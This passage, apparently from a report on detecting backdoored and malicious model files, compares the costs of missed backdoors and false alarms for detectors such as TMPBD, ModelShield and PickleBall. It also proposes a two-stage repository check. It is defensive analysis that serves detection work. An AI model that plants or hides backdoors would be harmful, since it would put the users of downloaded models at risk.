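| 2 in 3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1 |

If two in three models are backdoored, as in a typical test set, the standard threshold of 0.05 is best whenever a missed backdoor is more harmful than a false alarm. If only one in 1,000 is backdoored, that threshold is best only if a miss is about 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. At that rate, acting on TMPBD's alarms does more harm than good if a miss is less than 74 times as harmful. These figures are rough, because a single extra false alarm in the test would change them considerably.

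The same calculation can be used to compare two tools. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports results for ModelShield and PickleBall, which protect against malicious code, on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. PickleBall blocked all 84 but also rejected 51 harmless ones. In this test set, where a quarter of the files are malicious, PickleBall is the better choice if a miss does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, that threshold rises to about 460 times. A miss may well be that harmful when the malicious code can take over a computer.

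False alarms also affect some users more than others. Someone with several suitable models loses little by rejecting one, perhaps only the time for another download and scan, and can tolerate a threshold that produces more false alarms. A user with no alternative may have to accept a repaired network that makes more mistakes.

Neither of these users is harmed when a false alarm damages the provider's reputation, so a threshold that suits them may be too loose for a public warning. A repository could use a loose threshold to select models for a private second check, and publish a warning only if that check also finds a problem. In the repository of 10,000 models, a second check that also flagged 10% of clean models would reduce the 999 false alarms to about 100, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. If both detectors reacted to unusually distinctive classes, they would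 tend to flag the same clean models, and the second check would remove far fewer false alarms.
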